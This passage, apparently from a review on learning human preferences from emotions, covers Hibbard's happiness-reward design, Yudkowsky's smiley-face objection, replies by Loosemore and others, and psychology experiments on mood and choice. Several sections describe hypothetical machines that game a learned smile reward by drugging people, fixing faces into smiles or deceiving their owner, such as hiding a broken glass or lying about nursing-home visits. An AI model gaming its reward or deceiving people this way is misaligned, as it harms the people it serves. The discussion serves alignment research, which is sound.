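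Reward learning can also work well with no term for emotion. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned a route preference function for Google Maps from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by between 16 and 24 per cent. Many of those drivers were surely in a hurry, and some must have been furious, but across so many people, moods that affect choices in different ways may largely cancel out, and a small common bias may not change which route is best. An emotion model has more to offer the robot in the kitchen, which has one owner and learns from her mostly in the hour after her brother calls, provided that feelings influence people's choices as strongly and as regularly as these models assume.

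## Arguments over whether emotions reveal values or are what we value

So far the robot has used its owner's smile as evidence of what she wants. A designer could instead make the smile the goal and reward the robot whenever she looks happy. The robot would then not need to model her choices, temper or beliefs. Whether this is wise depends on whether happiness is what people want or only a sign that they are getting what they want.

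### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed something similar for machines far more intelligent than people. He thought that laws for machines, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human, would always be ambiguous and that a clever enough machine would look for loopholes, so he preferred to shape what machines learn. He argued that learning needs something to reinforce behaviour, and that emotions do this in people.

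Hibbard proposed a design that he called unconditional love for all humans. Designers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The designers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more capable machines as a reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy.

He wanted a machine that does more than react to the face in front of it. It could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and use these predictions as rewards. He warned against reducing its values to one number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted it to act like a mother who values each of her children and gives her energy where it is needed.

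### The smiley-face objection

The best-known objection comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, who suggested that Hibbard's machine would end up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. The picture is absurd, but the argument behind it applies to any reward that a machine learns from examples:

1. The designers teach the machine with labelled examples, such as photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats.
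2. Many categories fit these examples. "Smiling people" fits, and so does "smiling people and molecular smiley faces", because the photographs include no molecular smiley faces.
3. The examples therefore can't settle which category the machine learns. That depends on how it generalises.
4. A more capable machine can make things unlike anything in the photographs, and the categories that agreed on every photograph disagree about these.
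5. The machine makes whatever its own category rewards most, whether or not the designers meant to include it.

Yudkowsky uses black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side to show how many categories are possible. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Each new labelled photograph rules out only half of the remaining sortings.

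People find it obvious that a molecular smiley face doesn't count as a smile. Yudkowsky thinks this is because they know what they want the machine to do. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. What should count as a smile depends on the purpose of the sorting, which the photographs don't show.

Testing might not reveal the problem either. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it behaves well. It starts to misbehave once it can get smiles some other way.

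### Would an intelligent machine make this mistake?

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called an early version of the objection contradictory because the machine it describes would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) added that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognize human expressions more accurately than people do.

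A machine could distinguish smiley faces from people perfectly well and still make smiley faces if its reward counts both, so the charge of contradiction is mistaken. The 2001 design builds the recogniser first and then keeps it fixed, so nothing the machine later learns about faces changes its goal.

The claim about accuracy is a better reply, since designers could train a recogniser to reject smiley faces. But the machine would choose which cases the recogniser scores. Suppose the recogniser is wrong about only one in a million of the things the machine could make, the happiest real person scores 0.95, and a few of the mistakes score 0.99. The mistakes would hardly matter if cases were picked at random, but a machine searching for the highest score would always pick one of them.

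By 2004 Hibbard had changed the design so that recognition was no longer fixed. One set of learning processes would keep relearning how to recognise humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and another would learn how to make people happy by that standard. This answers part of the objection, because people can correct the machine when something new appears, for example by telling a robot that it has mistaken its owner's grimace for a smile. However, Yudkowsky points out that the machine must also recognise agreement. It could mass-produce objects that, by its own standard, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

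In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore takes Hibbard's side. The title refers to an imagined machine that is meant to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip. Loosemore argues that such stories depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine treats its conclusions as beyond question even though it knows that its concepts are vague and its reasoning fallible. If the programmers told it that the drip plan came from a design error, it would have to carry out the plan anyway. Loosemore thinks an intelligent system could not tolerate this contradiction and would redesign itself. He favours systems that weigh many weak constraints at once, so that no single definition of happiness determines what they do, and code that checks the machine's plans against what the programmers say they intended.

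His argument covers both smiley faces and drips, because programmers would object to either. But it works only if the machine already cares what they intended. A machine whose goal is to produce smiles could accept that its reasoning is fallible, check it again, and correctly conclude that drips produce smiles. It could learn from the programmers' protest that they had meant something else and still not change its plan.

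If a machine treats its reward function as a guess about what people want, as in reward learning, the protest is evidence that the guess is wrong. Loosemore's checking code partly takes this approach. Yudkowsky responded to the idea of such code by saying that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore answered that a machine required to ask before it acts would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He seems right, provided that asking is a condition on every action and not another score to maximise.

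### When the happiness is real

*SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a machine rewarded for human expressions of happiness could earn its reward from tiny mannequins or by giving people a euphoria drug. Recognising happiness perfectly would rule out only the mannequins, since people on the drug really are happy. *Magical Categories* describes an intermediate case, in which the machine has learned exactly what a human smile is and wires people's faces into permanent smiles. It identifies the smiles correctly, but they no longer show what anyone feels.

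Deceit raises the same problem as the drug. If a robot hides a broken glass from its owner, her contentment is genuine, so reading her face more accurately would not help her. Milder cases of deceit have already occurred in systems trained on users' approval, which a later section covers.

Hibbard answered this objection in the 2003 exchange by arguing that an intelligent machine predicts the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. He added that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but has never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-intelligent Machines* (2005), he proposed that machines should value long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure,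 and give the distant future heavy weight.

The weight given to future happiness affects whether the machine hands out ordinary drugs. Suppose a drug adds 10 units of happiness now and subtracts 2 units a year for the next ten years. If each year counts half as much as the one before, the machine scores the drug at about +8 and hands it out. If each year counts 95 per cent as much, the score is about −5. But no choice of weights rules out a drug that keeps people happy for life.

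In a 2006 discussion, the critic Robin Lee Powell raised with Hibbard the possibility that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered in *Two draft papers* (2006) that most people would not recognise this as life satisfaction, which they see in people who are active and have love, meaningful work and good conversation. Powell said he wouldn't do this himself because he cares what people say they want, and Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express emotion.

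This answers the drug objection, but it changes what the machine measures. A blissful person lying in bed now scores badly because other people wouldn't call her life satisfying. Deceit is harder to exclude. Suppose the machine secretly pays the owner's friends to like her. As far as she can tell, she is active and loved, and she would sincerely say that she is satisfied.

Hibbard (2014) went further in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposing that machines learn human values statistically and judge outcomes at one time from the viewpoint of people at another. If people today judge what happens tomorrow, the machine gains nothing by drugging them tomorrow. Most of them would also object to paid friends, so this version can handle deceit too, if the machine judges the outcome as it really is and not as the deceived person will see it. The reward is then what people think of the outcome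 beforehand rather than how they will feel, and they may be wrong about what they will later value.

A robot that uses feelings only as evidence has less reason to produce them. Suppose the robot in the previous section had put something in its owner's tea that makes her smile 95 per cent of the time, whatever she thinks of the dishes. A robot rewarded for smiles would still get its reward, but this one would learn nothing from her smile, and its probability that she values speed would stay at 0.66. If it didn't know about the tea's effect, it would raise that probability to 0.80, as it did after an ordinary smile.

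The same reasoning applies to the hidden glass. If she smiles at a cupboard because she believes all her glasses are in it, the robot should infer that she wants them unbroken.

### Feelings attached to ideas

Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives feelings a different role. He begins with the problems of inferring values from choices. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one test, young children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they will get the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway, so a learner that took their choices at face value would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

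Sotala borrows the concept of value from reinforcement learning, where a situation's value is the total reward an agent can expect from then on. He suggests that the brain stores something like these values in the feelings attached to concepts, so that human values are mental representations with a "context-sensitive affective gloss". For example, the owner might feel warmth when she thinks of her grandmother's glasses and dread when she thinks of noise near the nursery.

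The gloss changes with the state of the person or animal. Rats normally dislike a very salty taste but come to like it when short of salt. The gloss also spreads, so someone who is attacked on a street may come to feel fear at the thought of walking there, much as a learning algorithm passes value back from a reward to the situations that lead up to it.

A learner built on this account would first map what a person finds rewarding, including food, freedom from pain, pleasant emotions and moral approval. It would then map her concepts and the feeling attached to each, and use these to rank outcomes. Unlike a learner that counts smiles, it would measure how she feels about an outcome as well as how she would feel in it. For example, she might be horrified by the idea of taking a euphoria drug even if she would be delighted while on it.

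As a safeguard, Sotala would require the learner, before rewriting anyone's brain, to check whether that person's current values would approve, and to stop if they would not. But he also suggests judging unfamiliar scenarios by estimating how much reward the person would get from living in them. A perfect drug would score very well on that measure, so the check against current values is the only protection.

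Wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain. Sotala concentrates on liking because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He acknowledges that his framework makes no new predictions yet and doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. He cites a study in which high-school students' feelings about images they associated with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. This makes such feelings useful to a system learning what people want, but it doesn't establish that they are the students' values. A smoker, for example, may have fond associations with smoking and still want to quit.

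### A starting guess from other mammals

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose using research on emotion to decide what a learner should believe before it has observed anyone. They informally divide human values into those shared with other mammals, those added by human thinking, and those added by several millennia of culture. For the mammalian part, they use the seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

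Their learner would still measure behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning or a similar method. The seven systems would shape its starting guess, the P(R) in the previous section's formulas, so that it could learn from fewer examples. They mention a household robot that works out how nutritious the family pet is and cooks it. A robot that began by expecting people to care for the animals they live with would be less likely to need teaching not to do this.

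Suppose the owner is furious because the robot dropped a pan near the nursery, and her fury is four times as likely if she minds noise there than if she doesn't. A robot that started with a probability of 0.1 that she minds would raise it to 0.31, and one that started at 0.5 because it expected parents to protect a baby's sleep would raise it to 0.80. The list doesn't cover whether she prefers fast or careful dishwashing. It could also mislead the robot about her anger, because rage is one of the seven systems, and a robot that mistook the aims of rage for her values would treat her outbursts as what she wants. Sarma and Hay don't claim that mammalian values are the same as human ones, and they leave aside competing theories of emotion. They suggest that researchers could one day test the idea by inferring goals from videos of people and of other mammals and comparing the results.

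### Experienced utility and decision utility

Economists have a similar dispute about the word "utility". Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. Reward learning from choices estimates decision utility, while Hibbard's original recogniser would measure signs of experienced utility.

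They illustrate the difference with a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters. His choices reveal no preference, even though his gasp when he is shocked shows that one toaster is much worse.

People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In 1993, Kahneman and a different group of colleagues had volunteers hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent of the 32 volunteers chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

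Of the 21 volunteers whose pain clearly fell during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the longer trial. Their pain ratings averaged 8.5 out of 14 after 60 seconds and 4.4 at the end. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the choice to remembered utility, which tends to follow the average of the worst moment and the last one. If the pain was at its worst at 60 seconds, that average is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one, so the volunteers remembered the long trial as milder.

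Total experienced utility works differently. Under the axioms that Kahneman and colleagues set out, it is

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is how the person feels at time t, and v converts this to a common scale on which a neutral feeling counts as zero. Extra pain always lowers U. A learner that recorded pain moment by moment would therefore choose the short trial, and one that learned from the volunteers' choices would give them the long one. A robot that asks its owner for a rating once the washing-up is over has the same problem, and might learn to finish the clattering softly instead of sooner.

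Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems in two of the formula's assumptions: that the worth of one period doesn't depend on the periods around it, and that the order of events doesn't matter. If order doesn't matter, a life that goes from misery to joy is exactly as good as the same life in reverse. *Back to Kahneman* doubts that researchers can easily find periods of experience that they can measure completely and treat as independent of the rest of a person's life.

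### Choices that people endorse but don't enjoy

Some philosophers hold that a person's welfare consists entirely in how her life feels to her. Others hold that it consists in getting what she wants, even if she doesn't enjoy it or know she got it. Kahneman and colleagues say their analysis applies where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant measure, so they don't commit themselves to the first view.

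The cold-water experiment doesn't settle which view is right, because defenders of preferences can say that only well-informed preferences count. Kahneman and colleagues report that people who compare descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always choose the short one. The man with amnesia would presumably avoid the bad toaster if he could remember it. In both cases, people prefer the better experience once the mistake is corrected.

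They can also differ without any mistake. Suppose the owner visits her mother every Sunday. Her mother has dementia, no longer recognises her and is often cruel. The owner dreads the visits and feels low for the rest of the day, but when she is calm in the evening, she says she wants to keep visiting. The robot could falsely tell her that the nursing home has stopped admitting visitors. She would believe it, feel no guilt, and spend her Sundays happily in the garden.

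The lie makes her better off if welfare is felt experience, but worse off if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, even if she never discovers the lie. More information won't settle whether she is better off, because she already knows exactly how the visits feel.

Someone who holds the experience view can still object to the lie. A real robot could not be sure she would never find out, and the visits may give her a quiet sense of purpose that is itself a good feeling. There are also reasons to leave her alone that don't depend on her welfare. Kahneman and colleagues, who deny they are defending paternalism, mention the value of freedom and the risk that people will abuse the power to coerce others.

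Hibbard's original machine would detect her unhappy face every Sunday and learn to prevent her visits to her mother. His later versions would also consider what she says about her life. Sotala's learner might find dread attached to "seeing Mum" and warmth attached to "not abandoning her", and would have to predict which feeling she would side with after thinking it over.

If a woman is miserable when she visits her mother on Sundays, a robot that learns from her choices can take that misery into account without treating it as decisive. Suppose the robot has learned from her other choices that she would give up 2 units of reward to avoid a day this bad. If she still goes every week, the visit itself is probably worth more than 2 units to her. If she enjoyed her Sundays, the robot could not tell whether she went for her mother's sake or for the pleasant afternoon.

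## Experiments on how feelings change choices and ratings

To correct for anger, a learner needs a measure of how strongly anger affects a person's choices. The effect also has to be about the same each time, since a correction that fits one evening could make the estimate of what the person wants worse on another. Psychologists have measured how several feelings affect choices about risk, money and food. Only some of these effects held up when researchers repeated the experiments.

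### Fear, anger and risk

*Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) provided influential evidence that fear discourages risk taking and anger encourages it. Fearful people also estimated risks pessimistically, while angry people estimated them optimistically, closer to the way happy people did. The proposed explanation is that an angry person's sense of certainty and control carries over to whatever she considers next.

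Three of the four studies used questionnaires to compare people by how angry or fearful they generally are. Lerner and Keltner measured risk taking with a well-known problem about an epidemic, in which participants choose between a programme that saves a fixed number of people and one that may save everyone or no one. They measured optimism by asking people how likely they were, compared with other people, to experience events such as a heart attack.

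*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated these three studies with 780 American adults, compared with 601 participants in the largest original study. The table shows how much a person's score changed with each extra point on the anger or fear scale, holding the other emotion and happiness constant.

| Outcome | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
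| Preference for the gamble | +0.42 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Optimism, all events | +0.22 | −0.21 |
| Optimism about good events | +0.68 | −0.19 |
| Optimism about bad events | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Optimism about ambiguous events | +0.51 | −0.36 |
| Optimism about unambiguous events | +0.10 (not significant) | −0.14 |

Fear and anger had opposite effects on optimism overall, most clearly for ambiguous events, which people find neither clearly controllable nor clearly uncontrollable. But both made people more pessimistic about bad events, and fear had no detectable effect on the gamble. Lu and colleagues also tested hope, which resembles fear in its uncertainty and lack of control. This resemblance implies that hope should reduce optimism about ambiguous events, but hope increased it. In *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, the editor's summary of the peer review, Chambers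 (2024) reports a reviewer's verdict that the replication was "partially successful".

The effects are also modest. Someone whose anger score is one standard deviation above average would score about 0.17 standard deviations higher on preference for the gamble.

A robot could also easily get the direction of the effect wrong. People who are often angry are also often afraid and unhappy, and the figures in the table are adjusted for fear and happiness. Without that adjustment, Lu and colleagues found that angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall (a correlation of −0.15). If the robot knows only that its owner is irritable, it should expect a little pessimism from her. To apply the effect that Lerner and Keltner described, it would also need to measure her fear and happiness.

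Temperament also differs from mood. An irritable person may simply like gambles, in which case the robot has nothing to correct. Lerner and Keltner's fourth study made people angry or afraid before testing them, which is closer to what happens after the brother's phone call. They again found that anger and fear had opposite effects, but Lu and colleagues left that study for later work. The effects in experiments on fear and risk taking vary widely in size. They tend to be larger when something tangible such as money is at stake and when participants are clinically anxious, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

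### Sadness, disgust and prices

Experimenters can test incidental emotion more directly by causing a feeling and then offering an unrelated choice. In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004) showed each of 199 people one of three film clips, all about four minutes long. One clip showed the death of a boy's mentor, another showed a man using a filthy toilet, and the third showed fish at the Great Barrier Reef. Participants then joined what they thought was a separate study about the value of a set of highlighter pens.

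Half of the participants already had the pens and chose, at each of 28 prices, whether to keep them or sell them. The rest chose, at the same prices, between receiving the pens and receiving the money. The experimenters picked one of these choices at random and carried it out, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully.

After watching the fish, owners wanted an average of $4.80 for the pens, while people who didn't own them valued them at $3.70. This is the endowment effect, a common finding that people ask more for a thing they own than they would give to get it. Sadness lowered the owners' price and raised the other group's, so that people without the pens valued them more than owners did. Disgust lowered both prices. Lerner, Small and Loewenstein suggest that sad people want to change their circumstances, by getting rid of what they have or acquiring something new, while disgusted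 people want to expel things and take nothing in. *Misery is not Miserly*, a later paper on the effect of sadness, reports that sad participants gave up 30 per cent more money than neutral ones to get an item.

Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The Misery-Is-Not-Miserly Effect Revisited*, replicated the effect of sadness on buying in a new setting. Combining their result with the original gave an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which they call small to medium. If the prices follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen sad buyer would offer more than a randomly chosen neutral one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if sadness had no effect. Lerner was an author of both studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

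The effect of disgust has replicated less well. The supplement to a later replication, also titled *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, reports that disgust had no effect on prices, even though participants who felt more disgusted reported a stronger wish to expel and avoid things (a correlation of 0.79). Kugler, Noussair and Hatch, in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, repeated three studies with 1,239 participants in total and found no effect of disgust on unethical behaviour.

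Even a reliable effect can be hard for a learner to use. Suppose a robot helps its owner sell an old armchair online and buy a new one, and she is sad when she names both prices. If the results for pens hold for chairs, she will ask too little for the old chair and offer too much for the new one. A robot that has learned only that sad people overvalue things would correct her price for the new chair but make her price for the old one even lower. Its model needs a term for sadness that depends on whether she already owns the chair.

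### Hunger and next week's snack

Like an emotion, hunger is temporary and changes what people ask for, so it raises the same problem for a learner. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam. The options were apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later. When the experimenters returned, they pretended not to know the earlier choice and let the person choose again.

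Read and van Leeuwen varied hunger by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. They told each person in advance when the snack would arrive, so someone ordering after lunch could know she would be hungry when it came. Each group had 50 people. The last column of the table follows from the shares of people who changed their minds.

| When they ordered | When the snack came | Ordered an unhealthy snack | Took an unhealthy snack on the day |
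|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | about 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | about 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | about 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | about 70% |

People allowed for how hungry they would be when the snack came, but their present hunger still affected what they ordered. Among those who would be full when it came, hunger at the time of ordering raised the share of unhealthy orders from 26 to 44 per cent. Among those who would be hungry, it raised the share from 56 to 78 per cent. In the choice model with β at 1, this is equivalent to adding 0.8 to 1.0 to the value of the unhealthy snack, whether or not the person would be hungry later. That is close to the fixed push that the formal model assumed for anger.

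Whether people were choosing for now or for later mattered even more. About half the advance orders were unhealthy, but more than four in five people took an unhealthy snack on the day. Almost all of those who changed their minds switched from fruit to something less healthy.

Read and van Leeuwen explain this with a model in which people give extra weight to the present. In their example, a healthy snack is worth 25 at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one is worth 100 both times. If a person counts everything after the present at half its value, then on the day, the healthy snack is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. A week earlier, both values of each snack are in the future and are halved, so the healthy snack wins by 112.5 to 100. The person's choice changes even though their tastes stay the same. Davey suggests that inverse reinforcement learning could make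 progress with patterns as predictable as this one, such as planning at bedtime to exercise in the morning and then staying in bed.

A robot that modelled hunger but not the delay would therefore misread many of the choices in this experiment. It would also have to consider that asking people to choose in advance can affect what they do later. People who had ordered fruit were more likely to take fruit on the day than people who had not. Read and van Leeuwen suspect that placing the order influenced the later choice, though they had not planned to test this.

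The experimenters inferred hunger from the time of day, but people may also be more tired or bored in the late afternoon than at lunchtime. Direct replications of the snack experiment are hard to find. *No effect of hunger on attentional capture by food cues* (Neal, Pepper and colleagues, 2023) reports two replication studies of a related claim, in which hunger did not make pictures or other signs of food more distracting. This doesn't contradict Read and van Leeuwen, because people can want a chocolate bar more without noticing it sooner.

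These experiments also mostly measured averages across people. Each participant ordered a snack in only one state of hunger, or priced the pens in only one mood. The rise of 18 percentage points among people who would be full could mean that hunger has a small effect on everyone, or that it determines the choice of about one person in five and has no effect on the rest. The robot has one owner, so it needs to learn how hunger affects her in particular, which would require observing her many times in each state.

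### Which state's choices should count

People are bad at imagining how they will choose in a different state. The economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues call this the hot-cold empathy gap. "Hot" refers to states such as hunger, fear, pain or sexual arousal, and "cold" to their absence. After a huge dinner, people may say they will skip breakfast, and then eat it as usual. People who shop while hungry buy food they won't want later.

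Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment in which Loewenstein and colleagues offered people a choice between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. People who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried it and become curious. The first group had underestimated how much they would want the answers.

As with the person with a switch, even with perfect measurements of all this, the robot wouldn't know whether to follow its owner's calm requests or her furious ones, so someone has to decide which state should have authority.

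There are good reasons to side with the calm owner. The glasses will still be broken when her anger passes in an hour. People in a hot state concentrate on their immediate needs and may give little thought to anything later. When people expect to be in a hot state, they also often side with their calm selves. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would change what he wanted, so he arranged for his crew to ignore his orders. Read and van Leeuwen point out that he had no empathy gap, since he predicted his later wishes correctly and chose to overrule them.

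But calm people make mistakes too, including about the hot state itself. People greatly underestimate a pain they have not yet felt, as Read and van Leeuwen note of volunteers who had not put a hand in ice-cold water. A patient who calmly decides against pain relief may be badly wrong about what she will want. Calm people can also choose inconsistently. Among the employees who had just eaten on both occasions, about a quarter ordered an unhealthy snack and about 70 per cent took one, so favouring the calm state doesn't settle which of their choices to follow. And the owner may tolerate something on calm days that she has good reason to be angry about.

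Read and van Leeuwen suggest instead that the relevant preferences are those a person will have when the consequences occur. If the robot breaks a glass, the owner will find it in the morning, when she is calm, so her calm preference should decide how carefully the robot washes up. But if washing carefully means forty minutes of clatter while she has a headache, her preference tonight matters too. This standard seems better than always trusting the calm state, but it doesn't resolve every case. A smoker enjoys a cigarette while she craves it and suffers the consequences decades later, so both her current and her later preferences count.

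### When a feeling explains the choice

In the experiments so far, feelings mostly led people away from what they would otherwise choose, but a feeling can also be the best available explanation of a choice that money doesn't explain. The psychologists Joseph Heffner, Jae-Young Son and Oriel FeldmanHall examined this in 2021 in four studies with about a thousand participants in total. They used tasks such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing.

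Participants marked a point on a grid of valence and arousal to predict how they would feel about another player's offer of money, then marked how they actually felt when the offer came. The difference between the two points is the emotion prediction error. The reward prediction error is the difference between the money they expected and the money they were offered. Both errors helped explain whether participants punished the other player, but emotion prediction errors had the larger effect.

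Suppose a player expects to be offered $3 out of $10, is offered exactly that, and rejects it. Her reward prediction error is zero, so a learner that tracks only money cannot explain the rejection. The rejection makes sense if she feels much worse than she expected to, because she minds being treated unfairly more than she had foreseen. A learner that removed her bad feeling as a distortion would infer that she wants the $3 and advise her to accept the next such offer.

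This doesn't prove that the feeling causes the rejection. Her dislike of unfairness could cause both, and asking people to report their feelings may lead them to act on those feelings. Either way, the feeling contains information about her preferences that the money does not. To use that information, a learner would have to know what she expected to feel, which it can't see through a camera.

### Moods in training data

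Developers who train language models on human preferences collect comparisons from people who may be tired, stressed or upset. The experiments above used pens, snacks and gambles, and no participants compared two written answers, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about annotators. A bad mood might change what someone buys without changing which answer they judge more accurate.

As with the owner's requests, random errors would do less harm than a consistent bias. Suppose that rested annotators prefer careful answers to short ones by one unit of reward, and so choose them 73 per cent of the time when β is 1. Suppose also that half the comparisons come from the end of a long shift. If tired annotators click at random, they choose the careful answer 50 per cent of the time, which brings the overall rate to about 62 per cent. A learner that assumes β = 1 will still infer that annotators prefer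 careful answers, but will estimate the preference at 0.47 units instead of 1.

Now suppose stress adds two units to the value of the short answer instead. Stressed annotators then choose the careful answer only 27 per cent of the time. Their choices cancel out those of the unstressed half, so the learner estimates that people have no preference. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help if they all work the same long shifts.

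A developer could test for this without much difficulty by showing annotators the same pairs when they are fresh and when they are tired, in random order, and recording their mood each time. Some pairs should also appear twice while the annotator is in the same state, because people contradict themselves even when nothing has changed. The snack experiment suggests spacing these repeats far apart, since annotators who remember their first answer may stick to it. It also suggests varying the length of the shift as well as the hour, since a comparison between morning and late afternoon would mix up fatigue, hunger and boredom.

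### A learner that models changing foresight

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner close to the one this research calls for. It keeps the person's reward function fixed but lets how far ahead they plan change from moment to moment. In this model, the change depends on the situation on the road rather than the person's mood.

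Their method learns one reward function for each participant and trains several simulated planners on it. The planners differ in how many steps of reward they add up before relying on a rough estimate of the rest. Another network weights each planner based on the current situation, such as how close the nearest car is.

They tested the method on recordings of 52 people steering a simulated pedestrian across roads and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. On unseen episodes, it predicted 65 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 per cent of the drivers'. The standard method, which assumes that people look ahead without limit, predicted 55 and 63 per cent. A version that used several planners but kept their weights fixed within each episode predicted 62 per cent for pedestrians and 68 per cent for drivers. Letting foresight vary with the situation therefore accounted for 3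 of the 10 percentage points gained for pedestrians and 4 of the 9 gained for drivers.

The new method predicted people's actions better than the standard one, but the two gave similar estimates of what people wanted. Their estimated rewards had correlations of 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, nearly as high as those between repeated runs of the same method. Kim and colleagues say they don't treat the learned reward as the participants' true one, so the study can't show that either estimate was more accurate. A program that copied the participants without using a reward function predicted their actions better than both methods, with accuracies of 69 and 79 per cent.

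The study measured anxiety only with a questionnaire, and the learner never used the scores. More anxious pedestrians varied their foresight less from one situation to another, with a correlation of −0.30. Adjusting for their task scores weakened the correlation to −0.23, which was no longer statistically significant. Kim and colleagues add that differences in how far ahead people generally look could produce the result, even if anxious people adapt to the traffic as much as anyone else.

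They propose altering people's foresight directly, for example by putting them under time pressure. The same set-up could test the effect of an emotion. Experimenters could make participants anxious before some crossings and not others, give the learner that information, and check whether a single reward function predicts both sets of choices better than it does without the information. Because the experimenters set the score that participants are paid for, they could also check whether the information brings the estimated reward closer to that score.

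## Experiments on inferring wants from emotional reactions

People often infer what others want from their emotional reactions. When someone's face falls as she unwraps a present, the other guests can tell that she hoped for something else. Psychologists have tested how much people can infer this way, and their results suggest what a robot could learn from its owner's reactions, such as a smile.

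### What a face shows about wants and beliefs

In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) ran a series of experiments with people recruited online. In Experiment 1, participants read about Grace, who hears that a plane has crashed on a route her co-worker John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and she believes he was either on the plane that crashed or on a different, safe one. Participants learned whether John had survived and saw a photograph of Grace's face as she heard the news. They then rated how plausible each of the four combinations of want and belief was.

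The two wants, two beliefs and two outcomes make eight cases. Wu and colleagues blended photographs so that Grace looked happy if she got what she wanted and unhappy if she didn't, with some surprise mixed in if the news contradicted her belief. Participants could tell what she wanted in all eight cases, but could tell what she had believed in only the two where the outcome was both what she wanted and what she expected. They got her belief backwards in one case, where she wanted John dead, thought he was safe and looked happily surprised at his death. Participants judged that she had believed he was on the crashed plane.

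Participants mostly didn't infer Grace's beliefs from her surprise, though it should have revealed them. People who saw the faces without the story could tell which ones contained surprise, but people who knew the story judged a happily surprised face about equally likely whether or not Grace had expected the news. Wu and colleagues suggest that participants took the surprise as a sign of stronger happiness or unhappiness. In the earlier example of the broken glass, the robot inferred from its owner's surprise that she hadn't known about the risk, and that inference may still be sound.

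Experiment 2a added a photograph of Grace's face while she was still waiting for the news. Her expression stayed happy or stayed unhappy after the news if her belief was true, and switched if it was false. Participants now gave the right combination the highest average rating in all eight cases. Experiment 2b used plain expressions instead of blends, and participants succeeded in 11 of 12 cases. They failed when Grace wanted John dead, thought he was safe and looked surprised that he had died. This may be because people expect anyone to look surprised at a death, although participants did succeed when Grace wanted John to live and looked surprised that he had died.

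A small calculation shows why the extra photograph helps with beliefs. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely at the start, and Grace smiles with probability 0.8 when she gets, or expects to get, what she wants, and 0.2 otherwise. If John survives and she smiles, an observer can be 80 per cent sure that she wanted him to live, because the smile is four times as likely if she did. Her earlier belief doesn't affect this smile, so the observer learns nothing about that belief.

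Now suppose she was frowning before the news came. Someone who wanted John to live would probably frown only if she thought he was on the crashed plane, so the probability that she believed this rises from 0.50 to 0.68. The probability that she wanted him to live stays at 0.80, because someone who wanted him dead and thought he was safe would have frowned too.

### When the person caused the outcome

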